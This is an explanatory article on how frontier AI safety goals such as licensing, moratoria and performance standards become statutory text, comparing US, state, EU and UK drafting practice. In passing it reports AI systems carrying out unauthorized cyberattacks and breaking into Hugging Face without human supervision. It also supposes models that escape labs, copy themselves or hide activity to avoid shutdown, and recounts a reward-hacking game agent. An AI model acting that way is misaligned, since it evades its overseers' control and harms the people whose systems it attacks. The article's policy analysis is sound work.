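# Drafting ambitious AI safety laws: how goals such as licensing or a moratorium become statutory text

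## What a law on frontier AI has to contain

Frontier AI laws govern how companies develop and release the most capable AI systems. California, New York and the European Union have enacted them, and members of the US Congress have proposed stricter ones, including bills that would halt some of the work. The aim of such a bill usually fits in a sentence, such as "companies must get a license" or "companies must stop until the technology is safe." Turning that aim into law is harder because a statute has to settle who must obey, what exactly they may not do, who decides, what happens to someone who disobeys and when the rule stops. Judges will then apply the statute's wording, even if the sponsor described the bill differently.

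A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. No company could tell from that definition alone whether a law applied to it, so most frontier laws start with a measurable quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), and the usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOPs. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take a little under four months. Most state bills still base their thresholds on the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

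Frontier AI legislation targets rare but very large harms. Every American bill that CSIS compared covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Most also cover loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The current state texts set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that have already gone rogue and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

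Legislators have three main instruments against these harms.

A license is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as training or releasing a model above a certain size. A company must wait for the regulator to grant the license before it acts, even if the regulator doesn't respond.

A moratorium is a prohibition with an intended end, either a date or a stated condition. A prohibition without one is a ban.

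A performance standard sets a result that a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. An example would be "No released model may give a user working instructions for a nerve agent." A regulator could enforce this standard only with a test that shows whether a model meets it.

### The parts, and what courts do with them

A working copy of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows what a bill looks like during drafting. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Each of the copy's five pages has a header with the words "Senate Legislative Counsel", a draft code, and the date and time, March 24, 2026, 6:11 PM. The bill number after "S." and the committee's name are still blank. Every line is numbered, so a colleague can object to a specific line, such as page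 3, line 22.

About two of the five pages are **findings**, the statements of fact and opinion that open many bills. Sanders's findings are mostly quotations from technology executives and scientists about the dangers of AI. They don't oblige anyone to do anything. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion 2022), a guide from Congress's own research service, states that only a law's operative provisions create rights and duties, and that courts will not use findings to override the plain meaning of those provisions. Hawaii's supreme court once blocked a land sale based on the "whereas" clauses in a 1993 resolution in which Congress apologized for the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2009 because Congress had not designed those clauses to have legal effect.

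Findings still matter in some cases. They can help show that an activity affects interstate commerce, the usual basis for federal regulation, or that the harms behind a restriction on speech are real. But they may not be enough. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act despite acknowledging that it was supported by numerous findings. Findings can also backfire. The Americans with Disabilities Act opened with a count of disabled Americans, and in 2002 the Court read "disability" narrowly, reasoning that Congress would have given a much higher number if it had meant the word broadly. Congress had to amend the act in 2008 to reverse that reading. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) calls findings "generally unnecessary", which seems right for a drafter, though a sponsor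 who wants publicity will disagree.

**Definitions** matter far more, because a court applies the statute's own definition even where it differs from ordinary usage. Killion's example is relevant here because several frontier AI laws protect whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who had reported suspected violations to his managers, but not to the Commission, sued for retaliation under the act. He lost in the Supreme Court in 2018 because he did not meet the definition. A definition that uses "means" covers only what it states, while one that uses "includes" can also cover things the drafter did not name.

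The **prohibition or duty** comes next, and the rest of the statute exists to support it. Federal drafters write "shall" for a requirement, "may" for a permission and "may not" for a prohibition. The House office prefers the singular ("a driver may not run a red light") because, if the law said "drivers may not run red lights", a lawyer could argue that one driver at one light broke no rule.

**Exceptions** come next. Courts try to read them fairly but resist readings that would defeat the rule. A federal privacy law for drivers' records had an exception for use in connection with legal proceedings, and lawyers relied on it to find clients. The Supreme Court conceded that the wording could cover this but rejected that reading because it would have undermined the law's purpose. An exception for "safety research" in a law that pauses AI training would lead to the same kind of dispute, and a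 drafter should not rely on a court to read the exception narrowly.

A statute names a **regulator** to administer the rule and lists that regulator's **powers**. The Sanders draft would give the role to the Secretary of Energy, who could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that the bill would let the Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

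**Penalties** are easy to leave out. The Sanders draft has no penalty clause, and the nearest thing is the Secretary's power to make future permits depend on compliance. Killion warns that a prohibition may not change conduct without some means of enforcement. Without a penalty, people may also be unable to challenge a requirement in court. Congress once required most Americans to carry health insurance, then cut the penalty to $0. When two people challenged the requirement, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because a duty that nobody enforced had not injured them. Drafters also can't assume that victims will be able to enforce the law through their own lawsuits, because modern courts are unlikely to infer a private right to sue if the text doesn't grant one.

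A federal law takes effect on the day of enactment and lasts until Congress repeals or changes it, unless the text provides otherwise. An **effective date** can be a calendar date or an event. A 2009 nuclear disarmament bill was to take effect only when the President certified that every other country with nuclear weapons had comparable legal requirements in effect. Anyone who wants to pause AI without letting rivals get ahead will be tempted to use a similar condition. An **expiry**, or sunset, makes the law lapse unless Congress renews it, which Congress sometimes does repeatedly. By 2015 it had renewed one section of the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 security law, seven times.

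The last group of clauses sets the law's **relation to other laws**. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets stricter state rules stand, or a ceiling, which does not. Courts rely largely on the exact wording to decide which one Congress enacted, so a clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject may reach further than one that displaces laws "covering" it. A savings clause, which preserves other laws or remedies, does not always prevent preemption. One federal car safety statute expressly preserved common law liability, but in 2000 the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag because federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among restraints. Severability clauses, which direct a court to keep the rest of a statute if it strikes down one part, are more dependable because judges mostly follow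 them.

### Who writes the text, and how to tell what stage it has reached

A bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it, and the sponsor's staff usually settle the policy. Some of the language may come from outside Congress, and Killion mentions the executive branch and interest groups as sources. Companies supply language too. Anthropic, one of the developers that frontier laws would regulate, published a transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators.

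Each chamber's office of legislative counsel does the legal drafting. In a description reproduced by Budget Counsel, a reference site, the House office says it works on a "non-partisan, impartial, and confidential basis". Its lawyers ask whom the policy covers, who will carry it out, what happens if people ignore it, when it starts and which existing laws stand in the way, but they do not choose the goal. They ask members to send in their own findings, which the lawyers then edit. If the Senate office does the same, Sanders's staff supplied the list of fortunes in his draft. The House office also warns that some policies should not become bills, because nobody can state them precisely enough or enforce them.

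News reports often blur the stages that a text goes through, and the recent history of the FRONTIER Act shows how misleading that can be. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years. A discussion draft is statutory text that members circulate for comment. It has no bill number, and they can drop any clause at any time.

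On July 23 the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a rewrite under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text of the rewrite was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

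"The FRONTIER Act" can now mean either a bill that overrides stricter state laws or a plan for a bill that would leave them in force. The summary does not show which state laws would survive, because a court would have to decide which ones count as "more protective" based on wording that nobody outside the negotiation has seen.

A federal bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the President either signs it or lets ten days pass without acting while Congress is in session. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Most bills never reach the President. They expire at the final adjournment of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* explains, and a sponsor then has to introduce them again. States have similar procedures. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, an ambitious frontier AI bill, but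 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A bill's text can also change late, so quoting an earlier version can misstate the law. The bill that became California's SB 53 gained a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before the final version.

### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a license to develop AI or pauses its development. The accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as is giving the government access to models before release under a June executive order. California's SB 53 is in force, as are the EU AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). CSIS lists Illinois's S.B. 315 as approved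 by June 2026, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts at earlier stages. A Utah bill died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are pending in Congress. The latter, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. In early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

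## Stating the goal as a rule that someone can break

Before lawyers draft a government bill in Britain, officials set out everything it should do, and why, in a single document called drafting instructions. *Working with Parliamentary Counsel* (2011), a guide by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft these bills, reduces the instructions to three statements: what the department wants to happen, why it cannot happen without legislation, and how the law needs to change.

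An official who wants to prevent uncontrollable AI can easily state that goal, but explaining why it needs a new law is harder. Negligence law and computer crime law already cover some of the damage that a runaway system might do, though they mostly apply after the damage has happened, and the official wants to prevent it.

Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel doesn't want officials to send it a draft bill. A draft shows only what its own words would achieve, so the drafter can't tell a mistake in it from the policy. A prose explanation gives everyone something to test the eventual text against. The Office also warns departments against committing to specific wording during a consultation. The words often turn out not to mean what people thought they meant, so it would be risky to promise a phrase such as "meaningful human control".

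The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel similarly asks first for the end goal and then for the specific means of reaching it. Under the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Working with OPC drafters* (2026), senior officials should clear the instructions for a bill before the drafters see them, which makes it less likely that a drafter ends up choosing the policy. But according to guidance from PILON, a network of government lawyers in the Pacific, officials rarely settle every policy decision beforehand, and the drafter will often find more that need to be made.

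### Seven questions about one sentence

"Nobody should build AI that humans cannot control" is too vague for a prosecutor to enforce. An official would first have to decide which harm it refers to. "Cannot control" might mean that nobody can switch the system off, that nobody understands how it works (which is largely true of today's frontier models), or that one government controls it and everyone else doesn't. Suppose the official chooses loss of control, meaning that the operators cannot stop the system.

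The drafter also has to define the forbidden act. "Build" could cover training a model, copying it, connecting it to a web browser or a bank account, running it inside the company, or selling access to it. The danger arguably starts when someone runs the model, since a model stored on a disk does nothing. But if the law forbids only running it, the company could still keep the stored model, and a thief could copy it and run it elsewhere.

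"Nobody" would cover a student with a laptop. It might also cover a company that rents out chips without knowing what its customers train on them. Limiting the duty to developers would make it easier to enforce, but a customer could then strip the safeguards from a safe model without breaking the law.

The official also has to choose the point in a model's life when the rule applies, and this affects what evidence is available. While a company is planning a model, a regulator can look at budgets, chip orders and the intended amount of training compute. During training, the company can test unfinished versions. Internal use produces records of what the system did. The evidence is fullest at release, but by then the system may have been running inside the company for months. If the developer publishes the model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

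Proof is the hardest part of writing such a rule. A prosecutor who had to prove that humans could not control a system would usually have to wait until they had lost control of it. If a company instead had to prove that humans could control its system, it might never be allowed to run one, because there is no agreed test for whether a system will stay under control. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. The paper is about whether to regulate at all, but the burden of proof in a statute can have the same effect. Drafters often avoid the problem by using a proxy, a measurable feature that takes the place of the danger itself and that both sides can check, such as how much computation the company used.

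Breaking the rule could lead to an order to stop, a fine or a prison sentence. For a criminal offence, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel wants instructions to specify the forbidden act, the mental element, the penalty and any defences, including who has to prove them. The mental element could decide many AI cases. If the offence required intent, a company whose engineers believed they could stop their model would not have committed it. The British Ministry of Justice's *Introducing or amending criminal offences or penalties* advises officials to consider a new offence only if existing offences don't cover the behaviour and no other measure would achieve the aim.

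Finally, someone has to decide whether an action breaks the rule. A court would decide after the event, perhaps years later. A regulator could decide in advance if it had staff who could interpret the test results.

### Three candidate rules

Different answers to those questions produce very different laws. Here are three possibilities:

1. A person may not train an AI model using more than 10^26 FLOPs.
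2. A developer may not run a frontier model unless it can shut down every copy of that model within one hour.
3. A developer may not run an AI system if doing so creates an unreasonable risk that people will be unable to stop it.

The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel recommends testing a proposal with examples of what it should and should not cover. Examples alone are seldom enough, so the instructions should also explain what distinguishes the two groups.

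The compute limit is the easiest to enforce. It applies to everyone, a regulator could check it against records of chip use, and a company would know in advance whether it was about to break the law. But the limit doesn't depend on what a model can do, so it covers an enormous model that only forecasts the weather and misses a smaller, more efficiently trained model that copies itself out of the laboratory.

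The shutdown rule is closer to the original goal, and California's legislature passed a version of it in S.B. 1047, which was vetoed. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on the bill's design flaws, describes its requirement of a full shutdown capability for models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. The one-hour rule misses a model that does its damage in ten minutes, or one that hides its activity so well that nobody thinks of shutting it down. Yet the developer of a published model would break the rule even if people used the model only to translate documents, because the developer can't reach the copies on their computers. A drafter could fix this by requiring the developer to shut down only "every copy that it controls", but then the rule would no longer cover a copy that had escaped, which is the case the sponsor was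 worried about.

The unreasonable-risk rule avoids the problem of choosing the wrong number, but it can still cover the wrong cases. It misses a company that takes every precaution known to its industry, loses control of its system anyway, and persuades a jury that the remaining risk was reasonable. It could catch a company that left a capable system running unattended over a weekend on a sealed test network, if a court disapproved, even though the system had no way out. Anyone can look for errors in the compute limit or the shutdown rule before the bill passes, but nobody can list the unreasonable-risk rule's errors in advance because they depend on future judges.

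### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars would call the compute limit a rule and the unreasonable-risk test a standard, meaning an open-ended test such as "reasonable care" rather than a performance standard. *Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) cites the usual illustration, a pair of US Supreme Court cases about drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Holmes laid down a rule that a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop, get out and look. In 1934 Justice Cardozo preferred a standard of reasonable caution. Getting out could itself be dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to his truck.

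*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the standard economic treatment. A rule typically takes more effort to create, because the lawmaker has to work out beforehand what people should do. A standard takes more effort to use, because each person has to work out what it requires and a court has to do so again when it judges what they did.

The number of uses therefore matters. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $100,000 each time it is used, it recovers the extra cost after 100 uses. Millions of drivers use traffic law every day, so it makes sense to work out a speed limit once. A frontier AI law may apply to only a handful of developers, each making a few relevant decisions a year. On these costs alone, a legislature might do better with a standard.

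But Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that a court will define only after they have acted. This seems to me the stronger consideration for loss of control, because a court might not define "unreasonable risk" until after a catastrophe.

A developer also faces uncertainty in the meantime. A cautious one may spend heavily on lawyers and hold back harmless work, while a reckless one can assume that a jury would excuse its conduct.

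A legislature can try to combine a standard with precise rules by enacting the standard and giving an agency the power to write the rules under it, which moves the work of drafting them to the agency. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel considers it very unwise to leave part of a policy to such a power before the department knows clearly how the power would be used, because the drafter can't word it accurately without knowing that.

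*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, rejects technology-specific statutes altogether. It argues that they turn out brittle and entrench incumbents, and that the common law already provides general tools. Several failed statutes show that the brittleness is real. But common law liability works mainly by making a defendant pay for an injury, and no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that frontier laws address.

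### When the proxy stops working

Any precise rule will fit its purpose imperfectly. A speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, yet it is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". The Institute for Law and AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows a term from AI research, misspecification, for cases where the fit is so bad that the rule no longer serves its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game, so they rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to score more by circling in one place to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

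Congress made a comparable mistake with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress decided to allow it, with royalties included in the price of digital recording equipment, but wanted to stop people from making digital copies of digital copies. Lawmakers expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes, so they applied the act to "digital audio recording devices" as a proxy for the equipment that people would use to copy music. A device qualified only if it could copy "digital musical recordings", a term that excluded recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

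The tape recorders never caught on. The record industry later sued the manufacturer of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from computer hard drives. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the act did not cover the Rio. The judges conceded that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", because any manufacturer could avoid the royalties by passing music through a computer. They followed the plain wording anyway, and the act became obsolete.

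American export controls on supercomputers failed gradually. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It used speed as a proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and set the limit at 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers got faster and foreign companies began selling comparable machines, so the controls hurt American sellers while doing little to keep powerful computers from other countries. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

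Raising the number could not stop buyers from linking cheap computers into clusters, which by the late 1990s could outperform most supercomputers. A limit on each machine therefore no longer limited what a country could compute. The government still used MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a different measure of performance. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which MTOPS had no significant relation to its purpose. Training compute, the measure in most frontier AI laws, could lose its connection to the laws' purpose in the same way.

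A proxy can also be wrong from the first day. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition. Testing the definition on an ordinary new car would have made the problem obvious. The same exercise would probably not have revealed the flaw in the export controls in 1991, since few people would have thought to list a cluster of cheap computers among the cases the rule should cover.

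### Advice that is hard to follow

The simplest advice in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* is to use fewer proxies. The paper's example is the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, which declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal without relying on a proxy. Courts have had more than a century to work out what that means. A law that declared uncontrollable AI illegal would also need courts to work out its meaning, and they probably couldn't do so in time.

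If a drafter needs a proxy, the paper recommends identifying it as one and stating the rule's purpose in the text, possibly with an instruction to courts to interpret every provision in light of that purpose. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel is much less keen on purpose statements. It discourages those that merely summarize a bill, because courts may read something unexpected into any difference between the summary and the operative text, but it accepts that stating the objective of a particularly complex provision can help. A sentence explaining what a compute threshold is for would fit that exception. It is uncertain whether such a sentence would change a judgment, and the paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses. A judge in a criminal case might also hesitate to rely on a law's purpose to convict a company for something the law's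 wording permitted.

The paper also recommends regular reviews of whether a proxy still works, though it acknowledges that agencies often treat existing review requirements as a formality. A review only helps if someone can then change the rule. In Britain, correcting an Act is likely to take at least two years, according to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel. American agencies can amend their own regulations without a new statute, but they normally have to invite public comment first and then wait 30 days after publication before the change takes effect. They can skip some of these steps for "good cause", but they risk a lawsuit if they do.

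Export controls on AI chips show how long it can take to close a loophole, even when an agency is willing to hurry. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. Although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day", the department took a year to announce its revised rule, on October 17, 2023. It waived the 30-day wait so that the rule took effect within a week.

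## Choosing between a license, a moratorium and a performance standard

The Commerce Department took a year to close the loophole in its chip rule, but in June 2026 it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access to a frontier model. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes the order, which relied on export control powers to stop foreign nationals from using a model called Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling the most powerful version. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

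No statute required a license for Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government had created a licensing system anyway. He complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get permission, so every request would be refused. A license that nobody can obtain is in effect a moratorium, and to avoid creating one by accident, a drafter has to work out what each instrument allows before anyone knows whether a model is safe.

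### How the instruments differ

| | License | Moratorium | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what | The developer proves that its model passes | The state proves only that the developer did the forbidden act | The state proves that the model missed the required result |
| What the state must know first | How to test a model, and which results are good enough | How to recognize the forbidden act, and what would justify ending the prohibition | Which result to require, and how to measure it |
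| If the agency does nothing | The model stays off the market | The prohibition continues until its end date, if it has one | The company releases the model |
| Likelier error | Holding back safe models, plus passing any dangerous ones that the test misses | Holding back safe models | Letting dangerous models out |
| Earliest start | When the agency has staff and a test | The day the law takes effect | When the agency has a standard and a test |
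| How incumbents can capture it | They shape the test and can afford applications that newcomers cannot | They keep selling the models they have already released | They get their existing practice adopted as the standard |

A drafter can change several of these entries, such as the burden of proof, without changing what the bill is called. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block a model that fails high safety standards. In October 2026, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The government would have to show the judge a foreseeable and imminent danger, large enough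 to cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show the regulator that its plane is safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

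Drafters can just as easily reverse what happens when an agency misses its deadline. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision critique, Khan objects that this requirement would constrain companies least when the agency was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. Overload is a realistic worry, since Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order.

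A license and a performance standard both depend on a test that works. Khan finds no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the methods for cyber and weapons risks are also unsettled. A moratorium can start without such a test, but it will need one later if it is to be lifted only once AI is safe.

Defining a law's terms can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and according to Khan the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later. A licensing agency would have to write a harder definition than that.

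### Disclosure and liability

Two weaker instruments avoid most of these demands. One is a disclosure law, which makes a company publish its safety plans and test results but lets it release the model whatever the results are. A government may therefore learn of a danger and have no power to stop it. Amodei says Anthropic favored disclosure in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so stricter rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing S.B. 1047, similarly recommended "trust but verify", with companies publishing information and outsiders checking it. The states mostly took this approach. CSIS found that the strictest frontier bills had failed, while more modest ones, close to what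 the industry already did, had become law.

Liability doesn't require the state to test anything beforehand, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make companies careful. Liability can't undo a catastrophe, though, so a drafter would need to pair it with a stronger measure. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would combine a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions) with a government power to block unsafe models.

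### An invented example with 100 models

Suppose companies propose 100 new models and 2 of them are dangerous. The regulator has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. These numbers are invented.

On average, a license would block 1.6 dangerous models (80% of 2) and 9.8 safe ones (10% of 98). A moratorium would block all 100. Compared with the license, it would stop another 0.4 dangerous models and another 88.2 safe ones. Let H be the harm from releasing one dangerous model and C the cost of blocking one safe model. The moratorium is better if

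0.4H > 88.2C, which means H > 220.5C.

The license is much easier to justify when the alternative is no controls. It is worth having if 1.6H > 9.8C, which means H must be more than about 6 times C.

If a dangerous release did $1 billion of damage, the figure in current state laws, the moratorium would be better only if blocking a safe model cost less than about $4.5 million, a small sum for a frontier model. If blocking one cost $100 million, the harm would have to exceed $22 billion. Two people who agree on everything about the test could still want different laws, because someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill everyone will expect the harm to easily exceed that amount, while someone picturing a bad cyberattack may not.

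A performance standard that the regulator enforces after release could use the same test. It would also catch 1.6 dangerous models, but the public would already have them, so it would prevent only part of the harm. In return, the safe models that passed the test would reach the market without delay.

The answer depends heavily on how accurate the test is. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly fails a share *f* of safe ones, the license is better than no controls when H/C is above 98*f*/(2*s*), and the moratorium is better than the license when H/C is above 98(1 − *f*)/(2(1 − *s*)).

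| Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly failed | License beats no controls if H/C is above | Moratorium beats license if H/C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 4.9 | 4,410 |
| 80% | 10% | 6.1 | 220.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 29.4 | 68.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 49 | 49 |

The test in the bottom row is worthless because it fails safe and dangerous models at the same rate. With that test, a license is never the best choice. The state should stop all models if H is more than 49 times C, and allow them all if it is less. Licensing makes sense only to the extent that the test can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

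The table's figures also apply only if the regulator tests every model in time. Suppose it uses the 80% test but finishes only half the models. If the untested models stay off the market, as under an ordinary license, the law blocks 1.8 dangerous models and 53.9 safe ones. If the untested models can be released, as OpenAI's deadline would allow, the law blocks 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, provided the regulator can stop the models that fail.

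This arithmetic treats a blocked model as lost, but a temporary moratorium only delays it. That makes C smaller, though not necessarily small. Hyperdimensional points out that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. The arithmetic also leaves out the delay that a license imposes on safe models that eventually pass.

Foreign developers could weaken the case for a moratorium. In some cases, a moratorium would stop a dangerous model that a license would have missed. If a foreign company released an equally dangerous model in half of those cases, the moratorium's extra protection would fall from 0.4 models to 0.2, and the break-even point would double to 441 if C stayed the same.

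The need to learn more could be a reason for or against a moratorium. Ball thinks developers can work out what good safeguards look like only by releasing models and watching how large numbers of people use them, and a moratorium would cut off that information. But a moratorium would also give researchers time to improve the test.

Perhaps the biggest simplification is the assumption that the regulator knows the inputs. If 10 of the 100 models were dangerous, the break-even point between the license and the moratorium would fall from about 220 to about 40. A regulator that has seen only a couple of dangerous models also has no good way to tell whether its test catches 80% of them.

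### The argument over licensing

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for how approval of frontier models could work, quotes 2023 Senate testimony in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that made a license conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

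*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the fullest argument from that year and was more cautious. It said licensing might become warranted if models began to pose severe enough risks to public safety, and it distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. A deployment license is closer to what other high-risk industries have, but it may come too late. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a company can test it on outside workers, use it internally, or sell only its output without ever releasing it.

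Events in 2026 supported that worry. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. OpenAI now wants companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during development or evaluation, stages that come before a deployment license would apply.

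OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions since 2023. OpenAI once supported licensing but now wants compulsory testing, with the release decision left to the developer. Its June blueprint says the government evaluator should not approve or block deployments. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Later that month OpenAI supported the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic started by supporting disclosure and now wants the government to be able to block a release, although its draft bill would make that power hard to use.

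Critics close to the White House say both companies are lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the few laboratories at the frontier, and that those laboratories largely write their own rules today. The second point is strong, because laboratories that regulate themselves don't need to capture a regulator.

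Exempting small companies would not fully prevent regulatory capture. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could become a barrier to startups just as they reach the frontier, but she is more worried about who designs the tests. If the leading developers help write the measurements and also supply the data, the industry will in effect have written a law that looks neutral. This looks like the more serious form of capture, since the cost of training already keeps most startups away from the frontier. Her remedies include published methods, independent validation and leaving the final wording to the public body. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself.

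Ball mainly fears concentration of power. If officials let only a hundred or so companies use the best models, most of those users will be organizations that are already powerful, including the federal government. This is a good objection to the June 2026 restrictions, but a weaker one to a licensing law with a public standard, because any model that met the standard could go on general sale. The Anthropic (2026) framework also proposes limits on favoritism: an agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, could act only on listed violations, and would face expedited court review.

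Other critics doubt that the tests are adequate. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. It uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for a proposal that does not fit the harm it is supposed to prevent. A license that certified models as "safe" in general would be a clear example, because no test could support that certification. A narrower license would avoid some of this problem by requiring evidence about specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without certifying that the model is safe in other respects.

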